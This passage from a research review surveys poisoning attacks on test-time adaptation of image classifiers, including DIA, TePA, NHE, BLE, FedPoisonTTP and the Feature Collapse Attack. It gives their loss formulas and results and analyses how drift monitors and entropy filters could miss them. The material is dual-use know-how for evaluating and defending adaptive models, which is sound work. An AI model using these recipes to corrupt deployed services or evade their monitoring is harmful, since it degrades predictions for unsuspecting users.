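The estimates were off by 5 percentage points on average on CIFAR-10-C, 9 on CIFAR-100-C and 10 on ImageNet-C when the model adapted to one corruption at a time. Some combinations were much worse, including EATA on CIFAR-100-C, which was off by 20 points. Lee and colleagues tested corruptions and failures of adaptation, not attackers, but we can use the formula to work out roughly how an attack would change the estimate. Suppose every prediction in the batch of 200 is fully confident and the disagreement rate stays at 15%. The class-wise attack from the example would multiply the estimated error by 1.20, to 18%. The trigger-selective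 attack would multiply it by only 1.013, to 15.2%, although it adds nine wrong labels, or 4.5 points of real error. An operator would struggle to notice a rise of 0.2 points in an estimate that is typically off by 5 points or more.

A fixed number of triggered inputs could still raise the disagreement itself if their new label were easily changed. An attacker could avoid this by pushing the inputs well inside the target class.

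### Activations and the inputs themselves

The operator can also look inside the model, and recording each batch's normalisation statistics takes little compute. The jump in variance in the earlier example with four activations would be easy to notice. But real networks have thousands of such statistics, a careful attacker makes smaller changes, and fog shifts the same statistics.

Activations can still reveal errors that aren't apparent from the output probabilities. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, found that uncertainty was a poor guide for methods that adapt only the last layer, because adaptation makes the uncertainties of different inputs too similar. They got better results by measuring the distance between an input's internal representation and the nearest class prototype, a vector representing a typical member of the class. An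 attacker who matched the output statistics might overlook this distance. Nguyen and Nguyen acknowledge that they didn't test their attack against anomaly detectors that use internal features or against detectors of drift over time, so it is unknown whether either kind would detect it.

Another internal signal is how far the parameters have moved from their original values. It can't reveal an attack that works through one batch's statistics, and harmless adaptation also moves the parameters. Bar and colleagues found that established methods changed them unnecessarily even on images without any shift.

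Lipton and colleagues found that, on handwritten digits, a test on predicted labels detected label shift better than tests on the raw input images, and nearly as well as a test with access to the true labels. Raw images have so many dimensions that a real change is hard to distinguish from chance variation. A person looking at the images might do no better. Nguyen and Nguyen point out that malicious changes can resemble natural corruption, and that nobody can inspect a high-volume stream by hand.

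An operator could look for inputs with unusually low entropy, since poisoned inputs in Nguyen and Nguyen's experiments had even lower entropies than benign ones. This defeats a filter that discards uncertain inputs, but with 100 poisoned images in a batch of 200, a monitor that counted every input might detect an unusual number of very confident predictions. EDD can't show this, because it measures the inputs the attacker wants to leave undisturbed. The volume of traffic from each account is also informative, unless the attacker opens many accounts.

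### False alarms and the length of the window

A 5% false-alarm rate is high for a test that runs on every batch. After 20 normal batches, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. A service that handles 1,000 batches a day would have about 50 false alarms daily, and the operator would probably stop investigating them. Lowering the rate to 0.1% reduces these to about one a day, but in the arithmetic example the operator would then need about seven batches instead of four to detect the trigger-selective attack with the same reliability.

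Longer windows can make brief attacks harder to detect. If the attack affects only one of the four pooled batches, the operator detects it about 8% of the time, barely above the false alarm rate. Short windows are better for detecting brief, strong attacks, and long windows are better for weak, persistent ones. An operator who doesn't know the attacker's goal therefore needs both, and must split the tolerable number of false alarms between them.

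False alarms can reduce accuracy even when no person has to investigate them. Lee and colleagues tested a rule that restores the original model when the last five accuracy estimates are lower than the five before, or when an estimate falls below a floor such as 20%. Across six adaptation methods, the rule improved accuracy by 11.7 points on average, mostly by restoring TENT and EATA when they failed. For SAR and two other methods that were already working well, it lowered accuracy by about 5 or 6 points because the resets discarded useful adaptation. Comparing neighbouring windows also detects the start of an attack better than its continuation, because the drop between windows disappears once all ten estimates come from attacked batches.

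Schirmer and colleagues avoid the accumulation of false alarms with a sequential test, which limits the chance of ever raising one over the whole life of the monitor. They set that limit at 20%. Their alarm sounds when

lower bound on the average error so far > upper bound on the original error + tolerance

The monitor measures the original error on 1,000 labelled images from the training conditions. There are no labels in use, so it estimates the error there from the share of predictions whose uncertainty (one minus the highest class probability) exceeds a threshold. It then subtracts the share of predictions on the labelled images that were uncertain but correct. If 30% of predictions are uncertain in use and 8% were uncertain but correct on the labelled images, the error in use is at least about 22%. Since TENT lowers uncertainty over time, the monitor runs the adapted model on the labelled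 images again after each update to recalculate the threshold.

The guarantee depends on uncertainty remaining informative. Roughly, the share of uncertain but correct predictions must not rise above its original level by more than the share of confident errors. Schirmer and colleagues found that this held in nearly all their tests, but an operator needs true labels to check it. Confident errors make the estimated lower bound too low. This doesn't endanger the guarantee or cause false alarms, but an attack that produces such errors can go undetected. An attacker could instead make many correct predictions uncertain, which might set off the alarm repeatedly and lead to needless resets.

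| Monitor | What it detects | Data it needs beforehand | Main tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bar and colleagues | Entropies that differ from those in training conditions | Unlabelled images | Single and successive image corruptions |
| Lee and colleagues | A fall in estimated accuracy | None | Single and successive image corruptions, including failed adaptation |
| Schirmer and colleagues | An average error above a set tolerance | Labelled images | Image noise, portraits and satellite pictures from later years, an induced collapse |

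None of these tests included an attacker. The closest thing to an attack was the collapse that Schirmer and colleagues caused by setting TENT's learning rate so high that the model ended up giving every image the same label. Their alarm sounded shortly afterwards. An untargeted attack that ends in the same kind of collapse would probably set it off too.

Weaker or later attacks would be harder to catch, because the test averages the error over the whole stream. Suppose a model performs at its original level for 1,000 batches, and an attack then adds 20 points of error. With the 5-point tolerance that Schirmer and colleagues mostly use, it would take more than 330 attacked batches for the average to exceed the tolerance, even before allowing for statistical uncertainty. Restarting the test at intervals would shorten the delay, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm. A trigger-selective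 attack that changes only 5% of the predictions can add at most 5 points of error, so if the model otherwise performs at its original level, the attack could continue indefinitely without exceeding the tolerance.

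## Disrupting all predictions

An untargeted attacker has to harm predictions for other people's images to raise the overall error rate. Published attacks do this through either the normalisation of a shared batch or the parameter updates. The two routes differ in how much damage they do and what evidence they leave.

### Distorting a shared batch

Wu and colleagues call their method the Distribution Invading Attack (DIA). In its untargeted version, the attacker adjusts the pixels of the poisoned inputs to maximise

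average of −log p(true label) over the benign inputs in the batch

This is the cross-entropy loss, which training normally reduces. The probability p comes from the network after the poisoned inputs have shifted the batch's mean and variance, so the attacker needs the current parameters, the benign images and their true labels.

With TeBN as the adaptation method and batches of 200, the results were as follows.

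| Dataset | Poisoned inputs | Error without attack | Error under attack | Extra errors per poisoned input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 40 | 10.7% | 28.0% | 0.7 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 40 | 34.5% | 58.4% | 1.0 |
| ImageNet-C | 20 | 47.8% | 79.0% | 2.8 |

The last column shows the number of extra errors per poisoned image, calculated as the rise in error times the number of benign images, divided by the number of poisoned ones. In an evasion attack, an altered image can cause at most one error, its own. Here, each poisoned image on ImageNet-C caused almost three extra errors on other users' images. Using fewer poisoned images caused even more errors per image. Five of them raised the error by 9.5 points, or 3.7 extra errors each. The attack may have done the most damage on ImageNet-C because the model was already wrong on nearly half the images, so many of its correct predictions were probably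 correct by only a narrow margin.

Parameter updates reduced the damage a little. TENT's error on ImageNet-C rose from 45.5% to 75.0%, and error rose by 23.8 points even for the least affected of the six adaptation methods.

Under TeBN, the harm from an attack ends with the batch, so occasional attacks barely change the long-run average error. If the attacker reaches one batch in 50, the average error on ImageNet-C rises by only about 0.6 points, although users in the affected batch get wrong answers four times out of five.

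### Poisoning a model the attacker can't see

Cong and colleagues assume a much weaker attacker in their test-time poisoning attack (TePA), one who knows which adaptation method the service uses but not the network's architecture. The attacker trains a substitute model on similar pictures, designs poisoned inputs against it, and relies on them affecting the real model the same way. In the experiments on TENT and RPL, the substitute was a different kind of network from the target and was trained on different photographs.

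The attack's design depends on the adaptation method. Against TENT and RPL, the attacker alters an image until the substitute model's prediction is as uncertain as possible. Test-time training (TTT) adapts by training on a side task, predicting how far an image has been rotated, so the attacker makes the rotation hard to predict. DUA keeps a running average of the normalisation statistics and updates it from altered copies of one image at a time. Random noise was enough to disrupt DUA, and the attacker needed no substitute model.

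In the best-known result from this work, ten poisoned images cut DUA's accuracy on uncorrupted CIFAR-100 pictures from 76.2% to 41.8%. The drop reflects how much influence DUA gives each image. TENT was much harder to damage. On CIFAR-10, 40 poisoned batches (8,000 images) lowered its accuracy by 12.5 points on foggy pictures and 15.2 points on low-contrast ones. For RPL, the losses were 7.7 and 10.1 points.

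Unlike Wu and colleagues, Cong and colleagues measured accuracy on a separate set of 1,000 images after the model had processed the poisoned inputs, so their figures include only damage that stays in the model. In most tests the poisoned inputs arrived in one block, but the attack also worked when they were scattered through the stream. When a fifth of the batches sent to TENT were poisoned, accuracy fell by between 2.9 points on uncorrupted images and 11.6 points on low-contrast ones.

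The damage lasts only until the model processes enough benign images. DUA's accuracy on blurred images was 66.2% after it processed 500 poisoned images followed by 500 benign ones, and 44.4% when the benign images came first. Cong and colleagues describe recovery as inevitable for their attacks and leave the study of irreversible damage to future work. An attacker who wants lasting disruption therefore has to keep sending inputs, and an investigator who examines the model after a few hours of ordinary traffic may find nothing wrong.

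### Uncertain inputs that exclude the right answer

Su and colleagues noticed a weakness in simply maximising uncertainty. An image that leaves the model undecided between all classes may still lean slightly towards the correct one, and an entropy step will then strengthen the correct answer. Their Notch High Entropy attack (NHE) removes that possibility. For an image x with true class y, out of K classes, the attacker minimises

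L(NHE) = −(1 / (K − 1)) · Σ log h_k(x), summed over every class k except y

where h_k(x) is the probability that the model gives class k. The loss is smallest when the true class has a probability of zero and the others share the rest evenly. The true class is the notch in an otherwise flat distribution.

The effect on an update follows from the entropy formula. An entropy step changes each class's raw score in proportion to p(log p + H), where p is the class's probability and H is the entropy of the whole prediction. The table applies this expression to three invented predictions for a picture of a cat.

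| Poisoned picture of a cat | Cat | Dog | Fox | Push on cat | Push on dog | Push on fox |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.31 | +0.027 | −0.004 | −0.023 |
| Uncertain, with a notch | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.44 | −0.063 | +0.084 | −0.021 |
| Confident and wrong | 0.005 | 0.99 | 0.005 | −0.026 | +0.052 | −0.026 |

The first poisoned picture helps the model because the step makes "cat" more likely. The second trains the model to associate features typical of cats with "dog", and its step is about three times as large.

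Su and colleagues' explanation for the strength of such attacks, that uncertain inputs produce large updates, is only roughly right. The push is zero at an exactly even split, grows as one class pulls ahead, and shrinks again near certainty. A "dog" prediction with a probability of 0.999 would receive a push of only 0.008. In practice, an image seldom produces a perfectly even split, and an entropy step widens any small lead.

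### Confident inputs spread over the classes

An adaptation method can easily recognise and ignore inputs the model is uncertain about. Su and colleagues' second attack, the Balanced Low Entropy attack (BLE), therefore uses images that the model misclassifies with high confidence.

Merely pushing each image away from its true label would bunch the images in one wrong class and bring on the collapse mentioned earlier. BLE prevents this by giving each class its own wrong label. The attacker keeps a running table of how much probability the model gives to class q when the true class is k. From this table the attacker chooses a one-to-one assignment m that sends every class to a different wrong class, preferring pairs that the model already confuses. The loss for an image of class y is then

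L(BLE) = −log h_m(y)(x)

so the attacker pushes the image firmly into the class m(y). With four classes, cats might become dogs, dogs cats, cars lorries and lorries cars. If the attacker submits 20 images of each class, the model will predict each label 20 times, just as it would for unaltered images. An operator who counts labels will see nothing unusual in the attacker's own traffic.

An image that the model classifies confidently causes a smaller TENT update than a well-designed image it is unsure about, but every poisoned cat image moves the model in the same direction.

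Both attacks also need to affect images in other batches. Without a further constraint, the poisoned images have internal features unlike those of ordinary images, so what the model learns from them has little effect on how it classifies other people's images. Su and colleagues therefore add a regulariser, a penalty that grows as the poisoned image's feature statistics move away from those of its clean original. Averaged over TENT, EATA and SAR on CIFAR-10-C, the regulariser raised the error under attack from 20.0% to 42.0% for BLE and from 38.1% to 42.7% for NHE. It may also make poisoned inputs harder to detect from internal activations, but the experiments didn't include a detector.

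### How the attacks compare under stricter rules

Su and colleagues tested all these attacks under their grey-box protocol, in which the poisoned inputs arrive in separate batches. The table gives the error rate, in per cent, on benign inputs from CIFAR-10-C. TTAC adapts by aligning image features with those from training, both overall and within each class.

| Attack | TENT | RPL | EATA | TTAC | SAR | CoTTA | ROID | Average |
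|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7 | 21.0 | 18.0 | 17.4 | 18.9 | 16.5 | 16.4 | 18.3 |
| DIA, adapted to the protocol | 26.0 | 21.9 | 18.9 | 18.6 | 19.5 | 17.7 | 17.8 | 20.1 |
| TePA, adapted to the protocol | 33.8 | 22.4 | 23.4 | 17.8 | 19.5 | 16.6 | 18.8 | 21.7 |
| NHE | 73.9 | 72.4 | 29.7 | 18.7 | 24.6 | 17.5 | 17.0 | 36.3 |
| BLE | 54.1 | 52.0 | 45.2 | 34.0 | 26.8 | 18.1 | 19.1 | 35.6 |

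NHE and BLE had similar average effects but harmed different methods. NHE severely degraded TENT and RPL, the two simplest methods, and did modest harm to the other five. BLE harmed TENT and RPL less and the others more. The median error across the seven methods was 24.6% under NHE and 34.0% under BLE, so an attacker who doesn't know the adaptation method would do better with BLE, at least on this dataset. Neither attack did much harm to CoTTA or ROID, which keep the model close to its original parameters.

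A fixed model, which doesn't adapt, gets 43.8% of these images wrong. The attacked model was less accurate than the fixed one in five of the fourteen combinations of attack and method, and more accurate in the other nine. On ImageNet-C, it was more accurate in every combination. Even TENT under NHE made fewer errors (78.0%) than the fixed model (82.1%).

Concentrating the poisoned batches in a short period instead of spacing them out had little effect on the average error. It rose by less than a point for both attacks on CIFAR-10-C and fell slightly for BLE on CIFAR-100-C.

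### Why DIA looks devastating in one study and mild in another

On ImageNet-C, Wu and colleagues raised TENT's error by 29.6 points with 10% of inputs poisoned. Su and colleagues ran an adapted DIA against TENT on the same dataset with half the stream poisoned, and raised the error by 3.7 points, from 63.5% to 67.2%. Both groups used a ResNet-50, but they tested different severities of corruption. Su and colleagues object to assuming that an attacker has the model's live parameters and access to other users' images. They also object that TePA poisons the model before benign users arrive.

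Of these advantages, access to live parameters seems to matter least, provided the attacker can query the model and see its answers. In a test on the same three methods, BLE produced an average error of 42.0% using a copy of the model kept up to date from those answers, compared with 45.5% using the real parameters. For NHE, the copy worked as well as the real parameters. The adapted DIA was at a disadvantage because it worked from the initial model instead of an updated copy. But when Su and colleagues gave it their copy and their regulariser, the error of TENT on CIFAR-10-C rose only from 26.0% to 27.0%.

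Whether the attacker can see other people's images probably matters more, but the only direct evidence is for the targeted version of DIA. Wu and colleagues found that using similar images instead of the real ones weakened an attack with five poisoned inputs but made no difference with 20.

The remaining difference, the position of the poisoned inputs, probably explains most of the gap. When the poisoned inputs are in a separate batch, DIA's distortion of the statistics doesn't affect anyone else's inputs. DIA can then affect them only through the parameters, and nothing in its design makes that effect large. This explanation is an inference from how DIA works and from how little the other changes achieved, because no experiment has changed only the position for an untargeted attack.

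On this reading, the 79% figure applies to a service that mixes different users' images in one batch, and the adapted figures apply to a service that keeps each user's images in separate batches.

The stricter protocol also favors the attacker in places. By default, it gives the attacker half of the traffic, and the size of this share has a large effect. It also allows changes to each pixel of up to 30% of the full range, or about 77 on the scale of 0 to 255, whereas Cong and colleagues allowed 32. Su and colleagues point out that heavy corruption makes the alterations less noticeable.

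| Method and attack, CIFAR-10-C | 10% poisoned | 20% poisoned | 50% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| TENT, NHE | 39.2% | 62.2% | 73.9% |
| TENT, BLE | 22.4% | 27.6% | 54.1% |
| EATA, NHE | 19.6% | 20.1% | 29.7% |
| EATA, BLE | 22.2% | 28.3% | 45.2% |

When the attacker controlled a tenth of the traffic, NHE still nearly doubled TENT's error, which was 20.7% without an attack in this test. BLE added only about four points to EATA's error, so BLE's strong results depend on an attacker who controls a large share of the traffic.

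The criticism that TePA happens before adaptation begins is fair for its main experiments, but Cong and colleagues also mixed poisoned and benign inputs and tested models that had already adapted.

### Filters and collapse onto one class

With ten classes, NHE's target prediction has an entropy of ln 9, or 2.20, which is 95% of the maximum. EATA's entropy filter excludes images with predictions this uncertain at any useful threshold. This is why NHE, though very destructive against TENT, took EATA only to 29.7%, while BLE's confident images passed the filter and took it to 45.2%.

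The filter didn't stop NHE completely, and the ranking of the two attacks reversed with SAR, which is also designed to keep unreliable inputs out of its updates. On CIFAR-100-C, SAR's error reached 56.1% under NHE and 43.3% under BLE. The live model may make more confident predictions than the attacker's copy on some images, so their uncertainty falls below the filter's threshold. How well filtering uncertain inputs works depends on the method and the dataset.

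Confident inputs that all favour one class weaken the attack, because EATA and ROID give images from an over-represented class less weight in the update. Su and colleagues cite this, along with the collapse, as a reason for spreading the errors over classes, and their results support the decision. Even with the help of the regulariser and the up-to-date copy, the plain version, which only pushes images away from their true labels, raised the error to 23.6% for TENT and 19.4% for EATA. BLE raised it to 54.1% and 45.2% with the same help.

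These numbers show the collapse less clearly. A model that gives every image the same label is wrong 90% of the time on ten equally common classes, and TENT's error under the plain attack was far lower. NHE brought the models closer to complete collapse, which would mean 99% error on CIFAR-100-C. TENT averaged 92.1% error on that dataset and RPL 91.7%. An operator would probably have seen a few labels dominate the outputs, but this is also an inference, because the study reports error rates without label counts.

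TENT can also collapse without an attack. On CIFAR-100-C, its unattacked error was 60.3%, compared with 46.2% for the fixed model. Some of the weaker attacks reduced this error. Poisoned images that pushed each class towards the next one on the list lowered it to 33.9%, and BLE without its regulariser lowered it to 38.7%. Confident predictions spread evenly over the classes may have kept the model from predicting only a few of them. If so, the balance that hides BLE in the label counts also works against the attacker, and the regulariser makes the attack harmful.

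The R.I.P attack of 2024 makes the model collapse by reusing its incorrect predictions, reportedly without altering any image, so a check for manipulated pixels or odd features would find nothing. The operator might still notice an account that kept submitting images of the kind the model gets wrong, but could confirm the errors only with true labels.

### Damage that spreads through shared updates

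In federated learning, images stay on the users' devices, so two people's images are never in the same batch. A server sends a model to many devices, called clients. Each client trains its own copy and returns the changes, which the server averages into the next version. If the clients adapt to unlabelled images during use, a malicious client can harm the others through the average alone.

*FedPoisonTTP* (Iftee, Hasan and colleagues, 2025) adapts NHE and BLE to this setting. The attacker can't see what other clients send, so it estimates the next shared model from earlier versions and designs poisoned inputs against that estimate. The threat model has one malicious client, but in the main experiments five of the ten clients are malicious and half of their images are poisoned. The table shows the benign clients' accuracy under NHE, with and without ordinary averaging by the server.

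| Method and dataset | Averaging, no attack | Averaging, attack | No sharing, no attack | No sharing, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TENT, CIFAR-10-C | 81.2% | 78.0% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| CoTTA, CIFAR-10-C | 81.6% | 74.8% | 81.8% | 78.5% |
| TENT, CIFAR-100-C | 68.1% | 55.2% | 68.6% | 67.2% |
| CoTTA, CIFAR-100-C | 65.9% | 50.7% | 66.2% | 61.7% |

With averaging, CoTTA lost more accuracy than TENT, which Iftee and colleagues attribute to CoTTA updating more parameters. This appears to contrast sharply with the experiments of Su and colleagues, where CoTTA was barely affected.

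The columns without sharing cast doubt on that explanation. Clients that share nothing can't harm each other, yet benign CoTTA clients still lost 3.3 and 4.5 points. Some other difference between the two conditions must be responsible, such as which clients count as benign. Subtracting the losses without sharing leaves an effect of about 3.5 points for CoTTA and 3.1 for TENT on CIFAR-10-C, and 10.8 and 11.6 points on CIFAR-100-C. The attack clearly spreads through the average on the harder dataset, but little evidence remains that CoTTA is the more vulnerable method.

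BLE barely affected benign clients here. Their accuracy was 80.4% on CIFAR-10-C and 67.3% on CIFAR-100-C, less than a point below the unattacked figures. The regulariser was also less useful than before. It weakened both attacks on both datasets, since accuracy on the benign images of all ten clients was higher with it than without it. Iftee and colleagues write that the regulariser strengthens the attack, but that is true only for the benign clients in some comparisons. The clearest case is NHE on CIFAR-100-C, where it lowered their accuracy from 58.3% to 55.2%.

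They also describe the attack as stealthy because it limits the size of the malicious updates and keeps the predicted classes balanced. Those precautions should help against a server that rejects unusually large updates. But the main experiments measure only accuracy and don't test a detector.

### Whether anyone would notice

A service that suddenly gets three quarters of its answers wrong won't stay in use for long, whatever its monitors show. A smaller rise in errors can go unnoticed. With a tenth of the traffic, BLE added about one error for every 24 images that EATA handled. No single user sees the total, and someone who submits a few pictures a day can't tell the extra errors from ordinary ones.

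Even a high error rate doesn't prove that there was an attack, since TENT got 60% of CIFAR-100-C wrong when left alone.

A defender could run a fixed copy of the original model and count how often its predictions differ from the adapted model's, but successful adaptation also produces disagreement. On CIFAR-10-C, the fixed model is wrong on 43.8% of images and an unattacked TENT on 19.7%, so their labels must differ on at least 24% of images and could differ on as many as 63%. The minimum is 10% under BLE and 30% under NHE, so a disagreement rate of 40% would be consistent with all three cases.

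The attacker's inputs may be easier to detect than the damaged predictions. The operator already computes the adaptation loss for every batch, without labels, and Cong and colleagues found that poisoned inputs had unusual losses. For TTT, benign images had losses near zero and poisoned ones had losses around 1.5. Ordinary corrupted images also had higher losses than clean ones, so a simple threshold would raise false alarms whenever the weather changed. The loss should also expose NHE, whose images are designed to produce uncertain predictions. It should be least useful against BLE, because confident wrong predictions have low entropy.

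There are few measurements of how these attacks change benign predictions. All four studies mainly report error rates or accuracies, which require true labels. None of them tracks the label counts or entropies of benign outputs the way Nguyen and Nguyen later did for trigger-selective attacks. The studies therefore show how much damage an untargeted attacker can do, but they give only indirect evidence of how soon an operator would notice it.

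## Changing the prediction for one input or one class

An attacker can exploit a shared batch to cause one particular wrong answer as well as general disruption. Wu and colleagues pursued the targeted goal in most of their DIA experiments and treated general disruption as a variation. Their attacker adjusts the poisoned inputs until the model gives someone else's image the chosen label.

### Steering a prediction from elsewhere in the batch

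The attacker's task has one optimisation problem nested inside another, an arrangement known as bilevel optimisation. Let M be the poisoned inputs, v the victim's image and t the label the attacker wants:

choose M to minimise L(f(v; θ*(M)), t)

where θ*(M) is the model the service ends up with after adapting to the batch that contains M

L is again the cross-entropy loss. The attacker solves the outer problem, and the service solves the inner one by adapting. Each time the attacker considers changing a pixel, it has to work out how the model would adapt to the changed batch.

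Wu and colleagues avoid most of that work by treating the scale and shift parameters γ and β as fixed. They recompute only the batch's means and variances, which takes one pass through the network, and this leaves a single-level optimisation problem. In 34 of 45 comparisons, the simplified attack's success rate was within one percentage point of the full version's, and the largest gap was 2.5 points. The full version took about ten times as long to compute. An attacker using the simplified version also doesn't need to know which adaptation method the service uses. The simplified attack fails for networks without batch normalisation, where poisoned inputs can affect the victim only through the parameter update.

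The earlier example with four activations shows why an unaltered image can change label. Suppose a network labels an image "car" when its normalised activation is positive and "lorry" when it is negative. At first, the network labels A and B "lorry" and C and D "car". After D's sender alters D, C's normalised activation falls from 0.45 to −0.19 and its label changes to "lorry", while the other three images keep their labels.

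A real network combines many channels. A poisoned image shifts the victim's activation only slightly in each one, but the attacker can choose the direction of every shift so that together they favour t. Ten ImageNet pictures of 224 by 224 pixels give the attacker about 1.5 million colour values to adjust, and these need to satisfy only one condition.

### Success with the whole batch in view

In the main experiments, each batch of 200 images was a separate trial, with one victim and one wrong label drawn at random. There were 750 trials on each CIFAR collection and 375 on ImageNet-C. The table gives the percentage of trials in which the victim received the chosen label. The last column covers TENT and four versions of pseudo-labelling, which all update parameters as well as statistics.

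| Dataset | Poisoned inputs | TeBN | Five methods that update parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 10 | 25.9 | 23.2 to 25.3 |
| CIFAR-10-C | 20 | 55.5 | 45.7 to 49.5 |
| CIFAR-10-C | 40 | 92.8 | 82.9 to 86.9 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 10 | 46.8 | 26.1 to 32.1 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 20 | 93.7 | 71.6 to 87.3 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 40 | 100 | 99.9 to 100 |
| ImageNet-C | 5 | 80.8 | 57.9 to 75.7 |
| ImageNet-C | 10 | 99.5 | 92.8 to 98.7 |
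| ImageNet-C | 20 | 100 | 100 |

Chance explains almost none of this. The unattacked error on CIFAR-10-C is 10.7%, so without an attack, a victim input would receive a particular wrong label, chosen at random, about 1.2% of the time.

CIFAR-100-C was easier to attack than CIFAR-10-C, although the images are the same size and the experiments used the same kind of network. A model with a hundred classes has more decision boundaries near each image, which may be why a smaller shift was enough to change the prediction. ImageNet-C has a thousand classes and also gives the attacker about 49 times as many pixels per image. The experiments don't separate the effect of more classes from the effect of more pixels.

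Updating the parameters lowered the attack's success rate, as expected when the attacker ignores the update. On ImageNet-C with ten poisoned inputs, the rate fell by less than seven points.

The attacker's share of the batch seems to matter more than the number of poisoned images. Wu and colleagues kept the share at 10% and reduced the batch from 200 images to 10, which left the attacker with a single image. Under TeBN, the attack's success rate rose from 55% to 61% on CIFAR-10-C, stayed at 100% on ImageNet-C, and fell from 94% to 75% on CIFAR-100-C. Using small batches therefore gives a service little protection once an attacker gets into one.

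Further tests also weakened the suggestion that networks with more normalisation layers are easier to attack. The pattern held on CIFAR-10-C with 40 poisoned inputs, but with ten, the network with 16 normalisation layers was the most vulnerable, at 42%, compared with 26% and 16% for the two deeper networks. Wu and colleagues therefore limited their hypothesis to attackers with enough poisoned inputs.

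### When the attacker can't see or choose the batch

Wu and colleagues used ImageNet-C images with one kind of noise to test an attacker who could not see other users' images. The attacker added similar noise to images from the model's training set and used these as stand-ins for the benign images when designing the poisoned inputs.

In a harder version, the attacker also didn't know which batch the victim's image would be in. If 5% of all inputs are poisoned, a batch of 200 contains 10 poisoned images on average, and usually between 4 and 16. The attacker therefore made all the poisoned images identical, so that whichever ones arrived would push the model in the same direction.

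| Poisoned inputs | What the attacker lacks | TeBN | TENT | Standard pseudo-labelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Nothing | 92% | 92% | 72% |
| 5 | Sight of benign inputs | 64% | 52% | 44% |
| 5 | Sight of benign inputs, choice of batch | 60% | 44% | 40% |
| 10 | Nothing | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | Sight of benign inputs | 100% | 92% | 84% |
| 10 | Sight of benign inputs, choice of batch | 100% | 92% | 84% |

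With 20 poisoned inputs, every version succeeded every time. Losing control over the batch as well made little further difference.

These percentages are rough because one kind of corruption supplies only 5,000 images, or 25 batches. Each trial therefore counts for four percentage points, and even 25 successes out of 25 are compatible with a true rate of about 88%.

The attacker also still had the victim's image, knew the model's current parameters and could imitate the noise. Under the threat model, the attacker has no access to the training data, but the substitute images came from that data, so a real attacker would have to find comparable images elsewhere. If a service handles 1,000 batches a day and assigns images to them at random, the attacker would also have to submit 10,000 poisoned images a day to average ten per batch.

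### Why an attack on one class spreads

A class-wise attacker wants the same wrong label for every image of a class, including images that nobody has submitted yet. The shared statistics make this easier in one respect. When poisoned inputs change a layer's mean from μ to μ′ and its standard deviation from σ to σ′, every unaltered image in the batch undergoes the same change in a given channel:

z_new = a · z_old + b, with a = σ / σ′ and b = (μ − μ′) / σ′

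In the four-image example, a is 0.42 and b is −0.37 for A, B and C. The attacker can't choose a separate a and b for each image, so images with similar activations before the attack still have similar activations afterwards. In the later layers, images of one class tend to have similar activations, because training draws their features together. A shift that moves one cat image across the boundary to "dog" will therefore probably move other cat images across it too. Parameter updates have the same effect, since all images share γ and β.

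An attack on one class can also change predictions for other classes. Suppose a model scores "stop" above "go" by margins of 0.4, 0.7 and 1.1 on three stop signs. If the attack lowers each margin by 0.8, the model labels two of the signs "go". To change the third, the attacker has to lower the margins further, say by 1.2. For a no-entry sign that shares half of the relevant features, the margin between the correct label and "go" then falls by 0.6. If that margin was 0.5 before the attack, the model labels the no-entry sign "go" too.

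If the class makes up a share v of the inputs, a fraction m of it moves, and bystanders making up a share s of all inputs move with it, the target label's share rises by

m · v + s

Nguyen and Nguyen base their case against class-wise attacks on this excess.

An attack on a single image pushes predictions in the same way, but it only has to change the prediction for one image, whose activations differ in detail from those of the other images. The attack still has side effects on the other images, which prompted the stealthy variant of DIA, but a drop in accuracy on those images doesn't show whether their predictions changed to the attacker's label.

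The evidence for the spread is weaker than the argument for it, because none of the attacks that Nguyen and Nguyen list as class-wise is designed to make the model predict one chosen label for one chosen class. They say in their appendix that existing attacks mainly demonstrate untargeted degradation.

### The Feature Collapse Attack

The clearest mismatch concerns the Feature Collapse Attack (FCA), a label-free attack by Rifat and colleagues. DIA almost stopped working when they gave it the model's predicted labels instead of the true ones. They blame errors in the predicted labels, but these seem unlikely to be the whole explanation, since about four in five of those labels were correct on CIFAR-10-C.

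The name comes from neural collapse, a pattern that appears late in the training of many networks. In the last layer before the decision, the features of each class gather tightly around a class centre, and the centres are equally far from the overall mean. The network then in effect assigns each image to the class with the nearest centre. An attacker can measure an image's distance from these centres without knowing its label.

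Rifat and colleagues start from a formula for the risk that an input is misclassified, either already or after a small change:

risk = P(wrong now) + P(a small change can alter the prediction) · P(right now)

Their proof replaces the average of a product with the product of two averages, which is valid only if the two quantities are uncorrelated. For example, if one image's prediction can be altered and has a 50% chance of being right, and another's can't be altered and is certainly right, the average of the product is 0.25, but the product of the averages is 0.375. The proof doesn't cover such cases, so the formula is better read as motivation for the attack than as a derivation of it.

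The attacker adjusts the poisoned inputs to maximise a sum over the benign images in the batch:

L = d(feature, centre of predicted class) − d(feature, overall mean) + p · d(feature before adaptation, feature after adaptation)

Here d is a distance based on the angle between two feature vectors, and p is the probability of the predicted class. The first term rewards moving an image away from its own class, and the second rewards moving it towards the middle, where all the classes meet. The third rewards any large movement caused by adaptation.

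The second term steers images towards the other classes instead of into empty space. In a two-dimensional example with two classes, the centre of "cat" is at 0°, the centre of "dog" is at 90°, the overall mean is at 45°, and d is one minus the cosine of the angle. A cat image that moves to 45° scores 0.29 on the first two terms together, while one that moves equally far the other way, to −45°, scores −0.71. Without the second term, both moves would score 0.29.

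Despite the attack's name, the third term raises the error more than the other two combined. On CIFAR-10-C with TeBN, the third term alone raised the error from 20.0% to 34.3%, the first two together raised it to 23.2%, and all three raised it to 38.9%.

In the main experiments, the attacker has white-box access and an insider's help, knows the adaptation method, and controls 40 of the 200 images in a batch. The attacker may change each pixel value by at most 8 on the scale of 0 to 255. The grey-box version of the attack uses the model's original parameters instead of its current ones. The table gives error rates for TENT, and results for the other four adaptation methods followed much the same pattern.

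| Dataset | No attack | DIA, true labels | DIA, predicted labels | FCA | FCA, grey-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 19.7% | 33.6% | 20.7% | 38.0% | 36.0% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 49.4% | 62.6% | 52.7% | 62.2% | 60.0% |
| ImageNet-C | 42.3% | 50.7% | 45.1% | 50.6% | 48.6% |

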